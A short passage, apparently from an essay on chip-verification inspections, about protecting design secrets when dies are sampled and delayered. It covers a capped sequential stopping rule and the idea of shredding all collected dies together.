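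Design secrets are likely to be the hardest issue. Baker lists the protection of state and commercial secrets among the pressures on negotiators of nuclear verification, and delayering a die reveals far more than weighing a container. Stopping early helps somewhat because it leaves fewer files to copy or steal. Under the capped version of Wald's rule, the laboratory images about 54 dies from an honest operator instead of 89. The benefit is modest if all the dies are the same product, because the first one already reveals most of the design. It is larger if the sample covers several products and the inspector can reach a verdict without opening some of those products.

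Sealed collection puts the chip design at risk, because every unopened die is a complete copy of it in someone else's safe. Returning the unopened dies would reassure the operator but reveal how many the laboratory had used. The inspector could shred all the dies together, opened and unopened, on the reporting date while the operator watches. Nobody could then copy the unopened dies, and the operator couldn't count them.
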